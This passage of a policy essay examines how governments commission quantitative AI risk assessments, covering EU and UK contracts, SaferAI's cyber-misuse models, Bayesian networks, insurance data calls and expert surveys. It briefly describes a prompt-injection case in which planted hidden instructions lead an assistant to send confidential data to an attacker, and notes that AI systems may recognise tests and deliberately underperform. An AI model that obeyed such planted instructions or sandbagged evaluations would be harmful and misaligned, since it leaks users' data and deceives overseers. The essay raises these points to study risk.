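This order is sensible because a test is much more useful when the tester already knows which step in a chain of events it measures and how much that step matters. The AI Office also has legal powers over the companies it assesses, so the results could lead directly to a decision, as reactor risk assessments do when a plant owner applies to change a licence.

Specialists can estimate how much a model would help an attacker, but setting the thresholds also means deciding how much extra risk Europeans should accept. That is a political question, as Kent told the collider physicists. The consortium's work runs until around the start of 2029, so it is too early to judge whether its thresholds will change how the AI Office treats any system.

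Britain has commissioned a much smaller piece of work, a review by SaferAI of the methods that AISI uses to assess risk. DSIT signed the contract, worth £63,542.92, on 2 October 2025. DSIT's *Justification* (2025), the award notice, records a single bid and no open competition, "for technical reasons". The notice includes no deadline for the review and no commitment to publish it, so outsiders may never learn what SaferAI recommended or whether AISI took the advice.

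Commissioning this review was still a good decision. Governments have usually asked for outside criticism only after a model caused a public argument, as with the 1975 reactor study, or when Congress insisted, as with the laboratory in Kansas. DSIT commissioned this one before either had happened. SaferAI is outside the government and did not set up AISI's methods, but it specialises in risk modelling and may well advise a client to do more of it. DHS made that complaint about the academics who reviewed its bioterrorism assessment.

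### The commissions compared

| Commission | Question | Payer | Authors | Method | Published result | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US catastrophic risk assessment | How likely and how bad are six global hazards? | DHS | RAND | Literature review | AI risk "deeply uncertain" | Began the work the 2022 act requires; later steps unclear |
| US action plan on advanced AI | What are the security risks, and what should the government do? | State Department | Gladstone AI | More than 200 interviews | Warning and five lines of effort | Public argument; department disclaimed the views |
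| International AI Safety Report | What does research show about general-purpose AI? | DSIT, for staffing | Writers chosen by Bengio | Evidence review | Editions in 2025 and 2026 | Shared summary for governments |
| UN scientific panel | What are AI's opportunities, risks and impacts outside the military? | UN provides the secretariat | 40 appointed experts | Evidence review | Report in July 2026, brief in September | Supplied evidence for UN talks |
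| EU technical assistance | How should the AI Office assess serious risks? | European Commission | FAR.AI's consortium for the weapons lot | Workshops, risk models and tests | Weapons lot runs to about 2029 | Too early to judge |
| UK methods review | Are AISI's methods sound? | DSIT | SaferAI | Outside review | No commitment to publish | Unknown |

The same names recur because the field is small. Bengio leads both large evidence reviews, and SaferAI is helping build risk models for the EU while reviewing methods for Britain. Governments therefore have fewer independent opinions than commissioned projects.

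They have also spent little by the standards of the nuclear industry. The next table adjusts for inflation using American consumer prices and converts pounds and euros at typical 2025 exchange rates, so the last column is approximate.

| Study | Original price | In 2025 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor Safety Study, 1972–1975 | $4 million | $26 million |
| EU tender, all six lots | €9.08 million | $10 million |
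| Gryphon's study of gain-of-function research, 2015 | $1.1 million | $1.5 million |
| Staffing for the second International AI Safety Report | £720,000 | $950,000 |
| Gladstone's report | $250,000 | $280,000 |
| UK review of AISI's methods | £63,542.92 | $85,000 |

The reactor study cost more than twice as much as the whole EU tender and about 300 times as much as the British review. It covered only two plants, with fixed designs and parts whose failure rates the team could often look up. The EU lots average about €1.5 million each, and each lot has to cover an entire class of risk in systems that companies replace every few months.

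## Do the methods work for AI?

SaferAI, which is helping the European Commission build risk models and reviewing Britain's methods, published its own approach in December 2025. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, have proposed an alternative based on Bayesian networks, and a third group has adapted the risk assessment that engineers developed for reactors. All three groups think AI companies' current risk assessments stop too early.

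### Dangerous abilities and actual risks

Most leading AI developers have published a safety framework, which lists dangerous abilities and the extra precautions the developer promises to take if a model acquires them. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, compared the thresholds for cyber attacks in these frameworks and found few numbers. Microsoft's threshold includes "meaningful uplift" to attackers with little skill, and Google's is "sufficient uplift", but neither company clearly defines its term. Magic, a smaller developer, set a more precise threshold of a tenfold cut in the cost of certain attacks. OpenAI proposed a doubling of attackers' productivity but later dropped the figure.

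Even a precise threshold of this kind does not give the chance of harm, which also depends on the attackers and the defences. Some companies also compare each new model with existing AI systems, which can hide a steady rise in risk. If each of ten successive models raises the risk by 20%, none looks much worse than the one before, but the final risk is about six times the original.

### From a test score to a sum of money

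Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe SaferAI's method. The analyst chooses a scenario, defined by an attacker, a target and a way of attacking, and estimates the damage it causes in a year:

expected damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The analyst first estimates each factor assuming that AI gives attackers no real help. Specialists then estimate how the factors would change if attackers had an AI system able to pass a particular test. Once they have done this for easy and hard tests, an official can use a new system's test results to look up the estimated damage.

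*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyber attack. They range from invoice payment fraud against a company by an amateur with $1,000 to the theft of weapon designs by a national intelligence unit. The models measure all harm in dollars.

In one scenario, a gang of about ten people breaks into a firm with 75 to 250 employees, steals its data, encrypts its computers and demands a ransom of around $100,000. To estimate how many such gangs exist, SaferAI started with about 700 criminal groups and individuals who use other people's ransomware, and assumed that 200 were gangs of the right size. It then assumed that 40% of these gangs attack firms of this size, that 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of those get in through flaws in public-facing software. That leaves about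 ten gangs, with a range of 1 to 40. The evidence for some steps was poor. For example, published figures on how often ransomware attacks involve stolen data ran from 30% to 96%, partly because they measured different things.

SaferAI estimated that each gang makes about 200 attempts a year, with a range of 75 to 500. Multiplying this by the estimated number of gangs gives 2,000 attempts a year using the central figures, 75 using the low end of both ranges, and 20,000 using the high end of both. The range in total attempts does not yet include uncertainty about how often the attacks succeed or how much damage they do.

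To estimate the chance of success, the analysts used MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 tactics, such as getting in, moving through the network and stealing data. In the model, an attacker has to succeed at every tactic the scenario requires, so small improvements compound. If AI raised the chance of success at each of five tactics from 50% to 60%, the chance of completing the attack would rise from 3% to 8%.

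The tests came from two public collections, Cybench and BountyBench, each with 40 hacking tasks. For each factor, experts gave their best guess, their lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. They discussed their reasons and then estimated again. A computer then simulated the scenario many times, each time picking one expert and drawing values at random from that expert's ranges. This produced a spread of possible damage instead of a single figure.

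### Who made the estimates?

In the models, the best AI systems of October 2025 increased expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. The increase was largest for invoice fraud by amateurs, because AI could write convincing personal emails and research the victims. An AI system that could complete every task in both collections would increase the damage further. No single factor explained the increases across all the scenarios.

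However, human specialists estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, ransomware against small firms. SaferAI approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to make about 50 estimates, twice. For the other scenarios, SaferAI used Anthropic's AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five imaginary specialists, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values. The result of seven out of nine is therefore based largely on an AI model's estimates of how much AI helps criminals.

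SaferAI compared the simulated experts with the human experts on the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The humans therefore expected a much larger increase in total damage, sometimes more than ten times as large. Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth. The humans also made some odd choices. One gave a figure that was a third of the starting value, and another gave the same answer for easy and hard tests.

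Expected damage fell in two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large firms. The simulated experts thought that the AI tools of the time might hinder skilled attackers. But Murray and colleagues also found a flaw in how these experts expressed uncertainty. Suppose that without AI an attack has a 90% chance of costing $100,000 and a 10% chance of costing $10 million, which averages $1.09 million. An estimator thinks AI doubles the usual damage, but gives a narrow range around $200,000. That range leaves out the rare expensive attack, so the average appears to fall by more than 80%, even though the estimator meant that AI makes the damage worse.

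Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. They published the figures so that experts could pinpoint where they disagree, which seems a good reason. But cyber crime is one of the easier risks to model, since criminals attack firms every day and investigators record some of the results. An analyst modelling an engineered pandemic or a loss of control over AI would have no comparable starting figures.

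### Updating on new evidence

A Bayesian network is a diagram of causes and effects. Each point, or node, represents something uncertain, such as whether an AI model has a certain ability. Arrows run from causes to effects, and a table gives the probability of each outcome for every combination of causes.

Suppose officials think there is a 20% chance that a new AI model can write expert-quality phishing messages, which trick people into revealing their passwords. A criminal campaign using the model succeeds 30% of the time if the model has this ability and 5% if it does not. The overall chance of success is then 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 10%. If the model then passes a test that 90% of models with the ability pass and 10% of other models pass, the chance that it has the ability rises to 69%, and a campaign's chance of success rises to 22%.

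Officials can also use the network to reason from an outcome back to its causes. If they had learned of a successful campaign before anyone ran the test, they should have raised their estimate of the chance that the model had the ability from 20% to 60%. SaferAI also draws its scenarios as Bayesian networks, but in a simplified form that calculates the overall chance of success and cannot answer every question of this kind.

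Jackson and colleagues propose combining expert opinion with data by treating an opinion as a number of imaginary observations. An estimated success rate of 20% with a weight of ten counts as two successes in ten attempts. If investigators record six successes in ten real attempts, the combined estimate is eight in 20, or 40%. A more confident expert's estimate gets a higher weight, so it takes more data to move the estimate.

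This approach makes it easier to set a probability threshold and see how close a new model is to it. It also lets the analyst include defences as nodes. But the tables grow quickly. A node with ten yes-or-no causes has 1,024 combinations, and somebody has to supply a probability for each. The arrows also cannot form a loop, so a standard network cannot directly show attackers and defenders responding to each other.

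### Adapting the reactor method

Rasmussen's team could break a reactor into parts such as pumps and valves, look up how often each one fails and combine the rates in fault trees. Nobody can do this with a modern AI model, whose behaviour comes from an enormous number of values adjusted during training. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) compares the task to modelling "a control system whose logic could spontaneously rewrite itself".

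Wisakanto and colleagues therefore begin with four lists instead of a parts list: the AI system's abilities, its knowledge, the things it has access to, and the parts of society or nature it could affect. The assessor imagines each item in turn at its highest plausible level, with the others held fixed, and asks what harm would become possible. The assessor also looks for two kinds of failure: the system failing at something people want, and the system succeeding at something they do not want. Engineers are used to looking for the first kind, but Wisakanto and colleagues expect the second to do more damage as AI becomes more capable.

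The assessor then traces each danger forwards from the AI system to the harm, as an event tree does, and backwards from the harm to its causes. In one example, an attacker plants a document containing hidden instructions among the files an AI assistant consults. The assistant retrieves the document while answering an ordinary question, follows the instructions and sends confidential data to the attacker.

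For each path, the assessor places the likelihood and severity in bands that span orders of magnitude. A software workbook combines the results into a report card and records the assumptions behind them. Wisakanto and colleagues accept that this sacrifices depth for breadth, and prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. This is sensible when searching for overlooked dangers, but it is less helpful to a regulator who has to decide whether a system exceeds a limit, because the uncertainty in several bands can multiply.

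### When errors move together

The method estimates likelihood by multiplying three probabilities: that a dangerous capability exists, that someone misuses it if it exists, and that harm follows if someone misuses it. If an analyst is 90% confident that each probability lies between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, the uncertainty in the product depends on whether the errors in the three estimates are related.

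| | Low end | Middle | High end | High end divided by low end | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors are independent | 1 in 230,000 | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 4,300 | 54 | 1 in 15,000 |
| Errors move together | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 in 3,500 |

Independent errors partly cancel out, because one estimate is often too high when another is too low. Each range spans a factor of 10, which is one unit on a logarithmic scale, and three independent ranges combine to √(1² + 1² + 1²) = 1.73 units, or a factor of roughly 50 (10^1.73). If all three estimates are too high or too low together, the widths add to three units, or a factor of 1,000.

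The last column assumes that the errors follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale. The average risk, which determines the expected loss, is more than four times higher when the errors move together, even though the middle estimate is the same. An analyst who wrongly assumes the errors are independent will therefore underestimate the expected loss as well as the uncertainty.

Errors in AI risk models are probably correlated. An AI system that is unusually good at writing malicious software is likely to be good at hiding it as well. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of 22 experts on AI safety, cyber security and risk modelling, says that most current models assume independence with little justification. Estimating the correlations is laborious, because five factors form ten pairs and ten factors form 45. SaferAI deals with part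 of the problem by linking several steps to the same test and by using a single expert's estimates throughout each run of the simulation, so that a pessimist's estimates are not mixed with an optimist's.

The workshop paper's authors include people behind all three methods, so it is not an outside review, but they list the weaknesses frankly.

### Have other fields had the same problems?

One weakness is that nobody can list all the ways AI might cause harm. Reactor analysts had this problem too, since the 1975 study did not foresee the accident at Three Mile Island. They coped partly by using the growing operating record to estimate how common unlisted accidents could be at most. They also required several layers of protection, however small the calculated risk. A general-purpose AI system has far more uses than a reactor and a much shorter record. The workshop participants thought that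 many current models give only lower bounds on risk, because they cover only some possible scenarios. A lower bound can help an official choose between precautions, but it cannot show that a system is safe.

Touzet and colleagues compared risk management in nuclear power, aviation, cyber security, finance and submarines. All five combine probabilities with fixed guarantees against the worst events. In aviation, for example, American rules require failures that would prevent a safe landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can show that an aircraft meets this requirement because they designed it and know how its parts work. AI developers mostly lack that knowledge, so Touzet and colleagues want more research into provably safe systems. Until that research succeeds, an AI regulator that copies only the use of probabilities from older industries will lack much of what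 made those industries safe.

AI systems also change within months. In May 2024 one leading model could solve 12.5% of the Cybench tasks, and by late 2025 another could solve 55%. Most reactors keep the same basic design for decades, but epidemic modellers have to account for new variants, and astronomers recalculate an asteroid's path after each set of observations. SaferAI links test results to risk, so analysts do not have to start again for each new AI model. But a full round of estimates from human experts takes weeks or months, and criminals and defenders change their habits in the meantime. The workshop participants thought analysts should update a risk model when something important happens, such as a new kind of attack, as well as on fixed dates.

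Earlier modellers also lacked past accidents to study. The reactor team used failure rates from coal-fired power stations, and astronomers counted craters on the Moon. Analysts of nuclear war never found an equivalent, and nobody has been able to check their estimates of how likely such a war is. AI modellers can test some steps in a risk model separately. In an uplift study, for instance, researchers give an AI system to one group of novices but not to another, and compare how many in each group complete a hacking task. This can show that the estimate for one step is badly wrong, but not whether the whole chain of steps is right. It will also become harder to measure how much difference AI makes, because attackers who don't use it will be harder to find.

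Some participants suggested running several different models and comparing the results, as climate scientists do. If the models rank precautions in the same order, an official can act on the ranking even if the estimates of total damage differ. But models can also agree because they share inputs. In the dispute over nuclear winter, climate models agreed partly because scientists had given them the same amount of soot. AI risk models that rely on the same few experts, or on the same AI model simulating experts, could agree for a similar reason. Using simulated experts is also somewhat circular, because analysts are using AI to judge the danger of AI.

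People who adapt have been hard to model before, most clearly in the bioterrorism assessment of 2006. Its reviewers objected that the model should calculate the probability of an attacker's choice instead of taking it as an input. SaferAI's models also take attackers' behaviour as an input, with experts supplying the number of attackers and how often they try. This is easier to defend for ransomware, which criminals use constantly, than for rare acts of terrorism. But the models leave out any improvement in defences, so they may overstate the damage. They also treat each kind of attack separately, so they cannot show criminals moving from one to another.

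Some AI systems can recognise that they are being tested and behave differently, a problem with no real parallel in older fields such as reactor safety. If a risk model takes test results as its main input, an AI system that deliberately performs badly could make the estimated risk too low at every later step.

Finally, companies hold much of the evidence. They know how people use their models and which internal tests went badly, and they have reasons to publicise successes more than failures. Nuclear manufacturers had similar incentives, and one put the chance of a failed shutdown at less than 1 in 400 trillion, but regulators could demand an analysis before granting a licence. In aviation, companies hesitated to give safety data directly to regulators, and NASA set up a separate system to collect reports. The workshop participants suggested something similar for AI, with full details going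 only to trusted technical bodies. Outside experts could then check the estimates without publishing instructions for an attack.

### What do experts believe?

For the most extreme outcomes, including human extinction, there is no accepted chain of steps whose probabilities could be estimated, so officials mostly have surveys of opinion to work from. One of the largest is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which Katja Grace and colleagues published in January 2024. They received answers from 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals, and they worded the questions differently for different groups.

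One group's median estimate of the chance that future advances in AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, was 5%. Another group's median estimate of the chance that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome was 10%. The second chance cannot be higher than the first, because losing control is only one way AI could cause that outcome. Mentioning a specific cause probably made the danger easier to imagine.

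The Forecasting Research Institute used a more demanding procedure in a 2022 tournament. Specialists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) spent months exchanging arguments and revising their estimates.

| Outcome by 2100 | Median AI specialist | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
| AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.1% |

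The specialists' estimate of the probability of extinction was about eight times as high as the superforecasters', and months of argument barely narrowed the gap. Both surveys are also several years old, and AI has advanced a great deal since.

### Should governments use these numbers?

In July 2024 the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. They considered three ways to justify such an estimate. The first is to count similar past events, as insurers do, but no past event is similar enough to extinction caused by AI. The second is to calculate the risk from theory, as astronomers do when they use the laws of physics to predict an asteroid impact, but AI has no comparable theory. This is also the main difficulty with Tegmark's "Compton constant". The third is personal judgement,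 but they do not think that a good record on ordinary questions shows any skill at judging very unlikely events.

Such skill is hard to measure because, under a common scoring method, forecasters can earn excellent scores while being badly wrong about rare disasters. The method averages the squared differences between forecasts and outcomes. A forecaster who says 60% when the true chance is 50% scores 0.01 points worse on average than one who gives the true chance. Saying 1% when the true chance is 1 in 1,000 worsens the average score by only about 0.00008 points, although the estimate is ten times too high.

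Narayanan and Kapoor also object on political grounds. They think a democratic government should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable citizens can reject, and they prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates.

The usual reply is that a government that refuses to state a probability still acts on one. Suppose a safeguard costs $100 million a year and would halve the chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The safeguard is worth buying if the chance of the disaster is more than 1 in 5,000 a year. An official who rejects it because of its cost is acting as if the chance were lower. Stating the figure at least lets other people challenge it.

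Asking the question this way can also make a disagreement matter less. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the tournament's figures for the death of a tenth of humanity are about 1 in 600 a year for the specialists and 1 in 3,600 for the superforecasters. Both are above 1 in 5,000, so the two groups could agree to buy a safeguard that halved this risk even if they disagreed about how large the risk is.

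Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that both groups' estimates may be far too high, and that the calculation can justify almost anything if the imagined loss is large enough. If the loss were $100 trillion, the safeguard would be worth buying even if the chance of catastrophe were 1 in 500,000 a year, and no current evidence could show that the risk is lower than that. The calculation therefore gives officials a reason to state their assumptions, but it does not make the surveys accurate enough to justify a costly restriction by themselves.

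Their criticism applies much less to models of misuse that break an attack into steps. Experts still have to guess many of the inputs, but researchers can test some of them and can compare predicted losses from cyber crime with the losses firms report. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and no such rise appears in the records, researchers will know they have to revise it.

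## What are governments being urged to commission next?

Daniel Carpenter, a professor of government at Harvard, and two co-authors want the US government to apply insurers' skills to AI disasters that have not happened yet (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026). Insurers keep some of the best records of what disasters cost. The proposal would copy an exercise that the Treasury has run for terrorism since 2016. They made it in August 2026, four months after the Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve met leading banks to discuss the dangers of Claude Mythos, a new AI model from Anthropic.

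### An imaginary attack every year

Congress created the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program in 2002, after the attacks of September 2001. Certain insurers must offer terrorism cover to businesses, and the government shares the largest losses. Suppose an insurer collects $500 million a year in premiums and must bear losses up to 20% of that sum, with the government paying 80% of any losses above that. An attack causing $1 billion in claims would cost the insurer $280 million and the government $720 million. If total insured losses stay below a level set by law, the Treasury must recover much or all of its money through a surcharge on later premiums.

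Each year the Treasury issues a "data call", for which its Federal Insurance Office writes a scenario. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists blow up a hijacked cargo plane over a group of data centres in Virginia, while malware disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. The office specifies the exact coordinates and the kinds of building hit. Each insurer estimates its losses, including property damage and disability claims, and how much of them the government would pay. A statistical contractor adds up the estimates and gives the Treasury anonymous totals. Losses from one modelled attack on nuclear power plants came to more than $240 billion.

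All but the smallest insurers have had to take part since 2017, and at least 90% respond. By one estimate, more than 700 took part in 2017, whereas 57 firms joined a similar exercise at Lloyd's of London in 2023. The programme costs the government between $4 million and $7 million a year, not counting the insurers' own work.

A data call covers only two of Kaplan and Garrick's three questions. The Treasury specifies the attack and the insurers estimate the damage, but nobody has to estimate how likely the attack is. That may not matter much to a Treasury that wants to know how large a bill it could face. A data call on AI risk would also leave out likelihood, which is the number experts disagree about most.

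### Adding probabilities

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) had already proposed a procedure that includes likelihood. An agency writes a detailed story of an AI catastrophe, and underwriters estimate its probability and the damage it would do. They also update their estimates for past disasters. The agency combines the two sets of estimates, publishes the result with the story, and starts again with a new story.

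In one sample story, a terrorist uses AI to design a nerve agent and spreads it in twenty New York subway cars that 5,000 people then ride. A good story also shows where someone could have prevented the disaster, so officials can learn from it even if the numbers are poor.

The mathematical model sorts catastrophes into those people have observed, those they have only imagined, and those that "God alone knows". Each kind of catastrophe strikes at an average rate of λ times a year and does average damage ξ, so its expected loss is λ × ξ a year. Every new story moves one catastrophe from the unknown group to the imagined group. For each imagined catastrophe, an analyst who relies on history alone underestimates the yearly loss by

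(1 − π) × λ × ξ

where π is the share of the imagined risk that the analyst notices anyway. If a catastrophe has a 1 in 200 chance each year and would cost $400 billion, the expected loss is $2 billion a year. An analyst who notices a quarter of that will be $1.5 billion too low, and will also underestimate how widely losses could vary. The benefit of writing stories is greatest at the start and may shrink as other analysts get better at imagining disasters for themselves. The procedure deliberately leaves out slow, continuous harm.

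The formula measures the analyst's error against the underwriters' estimate, not the truth, so it does not show that the procedure works. Carpenter and colleagues allow for random errors in the underwriters' figures, which make the result less certain but leave the average unchanged. A consistent error would be more serious. If the underwriters put the loss in the example at three times its true value of $2 billion a year, they would say $6 billion. The analyst who noticed only a quarter of that amount would say $1.5 billion, which is much closer to the truth.

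Carpenter and colleagues recognise that "hyperanxious" estimates could lead a regulator to ban or delay a useful technology. They recommend separating the people who write the stories from the underwriters, and studying several kinds of risk in parallel. Separation stops writers from grading their own stories, but it will not help much if both groups have the same fears. Publishing detailed attack plans also carries a danger, because attackers can respond to what the defender publishes, as Brown and Cox showed.

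### Losses that nobody insures

Insurers know from past claims what a wrecked building or a month of lost business costs. They have no such records for the collapse of a government, and could never have them for human extinction. An estimate limited to insured losses would therefore leave out much of the worst harm an AI catastrophe could cause.

Insurers are also withdrawing AI coverage. State regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from business policies, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. An insurer that excludes AI from all its policies could truthfully answer an AI data call with zero.

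According to CSIS, generative AI fails three of the nine tests insurers use to decide whether a risk is insurable. The largest possible loss is too big, there are too few past losses to show how often they occur, and insurers cannot see how their customers use AI. A fault in one widely used model could also harm thousands of customers at once, so an insurer could not rely on most of them avoiding a loss in any given year.

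Carpenter and colleagues reply that an AI disaster would mostly do familiar kinds of damage, and that terrorism also seemed uninsurable in the autumn of 2001. Their reply is convincing for an attack on a cloud provider, which the terrorism data call already includes, but weak for loss of control over an AI system, because nobody knows what kinds of damage that would do. An AI data call would also have to cover uninsured losses, many of which economists or public health specialists could estimate better than underwriters.

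CSIS recommends starting with a federal database of AI incidents, modelled on the one for aviation. It considers this the cheapest of its four recommendations, and the data would help underwriters estimate how often AI causes losses. It also wants Congress to prepare a federal backstop for the largest AI losses, like the one the Price-Anderson Act provides for nuclear reactors.

### Who should choose the auditor?

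Touzet and colleagues suggest making risk models part of the decision to release an AI system. Regulators would require developers to model the risk, independent experts would audit the model, and regulators would compare the result with a threshold set in advance. Owners of American nuclear reactors already go through a similar process when they want to change a licence.

This would take a lot of expert time. SaferAI used human specialists for one of its nine cyber scenarios. Using them for all nine would have required about 8,100 estimates, and cyber attacks are only one kind of risk.

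The regulator would also have to say whether the middle value or the average must fall below the limit. Three uncertain estimates whose errors move together can give a middle value of 1 in 32,000 and an average of 1 in 3,500, as in the earlier example. If the limit were 1 in 10,000, the system would pass on the middle value and fail on the average. A developer allowed to choose after seeing the results would choose the middle value.

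Touzet and colleagues leave open who should do the auditing. If developers choose and pay their own auditors, the auditors have a reason to be lenient, because they will want to be hired again. The developer may also control what the public learns. In November 2026, Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the House of Commons business committee, complained to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Byrne transcribed the exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026).

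CSIS wants governments to license independent verification organisations. Licensing can exclude incompetent auditors, but a developer could still choose the most lenient licensed one. Burnham suggested that independent experts might work inside AI companies, where they would see more but would depend on the companies' daily cooperation.

Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) proposes a mixture of internal evaluation, assessment by qualified outsiders and government testing, with more outside scrutiny as the risk grows. Microsoft wants the law to require government tests of the most advanced models before release. Companies rarely ask for this, though a large developer can afford the tests more easily than a small competitor.

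The best arrangement is probably for the regulator to assign the auditor and charge the developer. The auditor then has no reason to please the developer, although it may still want to please the regulator. The bigger obstacle is a shortage of auditors. The field is so small that the people qualified to audit a risk model might well have helped to design it.

### A threshold for Parliament

In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee said that no auditor can say whether a risk is acceptable. It listed ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety, and the first was that nobody has defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable. The committee thought that the government, accountable to Parliament and informed by researchers, must ultimately make these decisions.

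Several of the other gaps concern legal powers. Britain's AI Security Institute depends on voluntary cooperation, so it may not see a model before release or hear about an incident. Companies also have no obligation to act if the institute thinks a model is more dangerous than they do. The committee wants laws to fill these gaps, including a duty on developers to prevent harm.

In September the AI minister, Narayan (2026), wrote to Byrne that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". On 30 November Burnham set out four principles: human control, openness about risks, independent verification and AI for good. Byrne welcomed them and said they echoed his committee's report.

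Six days later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced models. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports his argument that Britain might lose access to technology developed overseas if it regulated alone. The committee had wanted legislation even though it noted that most leading developers are American or Chinese and outside British jurisdiction.

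Reynolds's objection applies to compulsory tests, not to the committee's first request. Britain could decide how much risk it will accept without imposing anything on a foreign company, and could use that decision when it buys AI for public services or plans for emergencies. His interview was not a formal reply to the report. Formal replies are usually due within two months, as with the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), so this one should come by about 18 January 2027.

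### How much spending would the risk justify?

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has tried to calculate how much a country should spend to reduce the risk of extinction from AI (*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, 2025). He starts from the value of about $10 million that American agencies put on a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. His main results do not count future generations. For comparison, he notes that Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the COVID-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3%.

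If s is the share of GDP to spend each year, his formula is:

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness of spending × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls if spending rises by 1%. Jones thinks 0.01 is a plausible minimum. He assumes a risk of 1% and values a life at 180 years of average consumption, which gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 1.8%. One per cent of American GDP is roughly $290 billion a year.

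Jones's full model gives a much higher answer, 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. Halving the assumed risk to 0.5% lowers this to 8.3%. The model assumes that money can remove at most half of the risk, and that spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. Nobody has measured how well such spending works. Changing the second assumption while keeping the rest of his baseline gives very different results.

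| Share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would remove | Best yearly spending, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| 10% | Nothing |
| 20% | 7% |
| 50% (Jones's baseline) | 16% |
| 90% | 11% |

Below about 15% effectiveness, spending does too little good to be worthwhile. At 90%, the best share of GDP to spend falls again because a smaller sum is enough. Jones also ran the model many times with randomly drawn values, and the best share averaged more than 8% of GDP. But he drew effectiveness evenly from between 0 and 99%, so the average partly reflects a guess about what the money can do. He acknowledges that spending nothing is best if the risk is low and spending is ineffective.

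The justified level of spending also depends on the estimate of risk. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median specialist put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, or about 0.4% a decade if spread evenly. Under Jones's other assumptions, that risk would justify spending about 5% of GDP, while the superforecasters' median of 0.38% by 2100 would justify no spending.

Jones makes a reasonable case that governments should look hard for ways to reduce the risk, since the benefit could be enormous, but he does not identify what they should buy. A risk model could help by showing which step towards a disaster a safeguard would interrupt and how much difference that would make. The Reactor Safety Study cost $26 million in today's money, less than 0.01% of the $290 billion.

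### The case against another study

Commissioning a model need not hold up a decision. Burnham announced his principles the day after receiving a letter in which the AI Security Institute warned that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. The passages he read out described this as "highly uncertain" and gave no probability. One objection to commissioning models is that studies take too long, and a minister who doesn't want to act can always say that the experts have not finished. Congress set up the terrorism insurance programme in 2002, but the first data call came 14 years later, and AI developers replace their systems every few months.

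A number can also look more reliable than it is. The figure "15.8% of GDP" is more precise than Jones's inputs justify, and a newspaper is unlikely to print the table of assumptions beside it. Carpenter and colleagues think underwriting would calm exaggerated fears, but an official loss estimate could just as easily give a guess more authority than it deserves.

Industry may also gain too much influence over the results. Microsoft wants governments to keep authority over the requirements, but to build on standards that companies are already developing and to involve industry experts from the start. Governments need that expertise, but companies would then help write the tests that their own products must pass. Insurers are only a partial safeguard. Moody's, a risk analysis firm, is developing a commercial tool to sort losses for the terrorism data call. If most insurers bought a similar tool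 for AI, hundreds of answers could depend on one firm's assumptions.

Some of the people calling for more modelling also have a financial interest in it. Most of Touzet's co-authors work for SaferAI, which governments pay to do such work. Carpenter acknowledges research support from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, part of a network that has long funded work on AI risk.

Finally, officials may use a number to justify something they have already decided. Congress had Brookhaven's estimate of reactor damage when it capped the industry's liability in 1957, but the estimate had little influence on the size of the cap. CSIS wants a similar backstop for AI, and companies could use almost any official estimate of losses to their advantage, citing a high figure as proof that they need public cover or a low one as proof that their systems are safe. Setting the limit on acceptable risk before anyone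 has a result, as Kent proposed for physics experiments, would make this harder. Ministers would then have to commit to a number, and Burnham's four principles do not include one.
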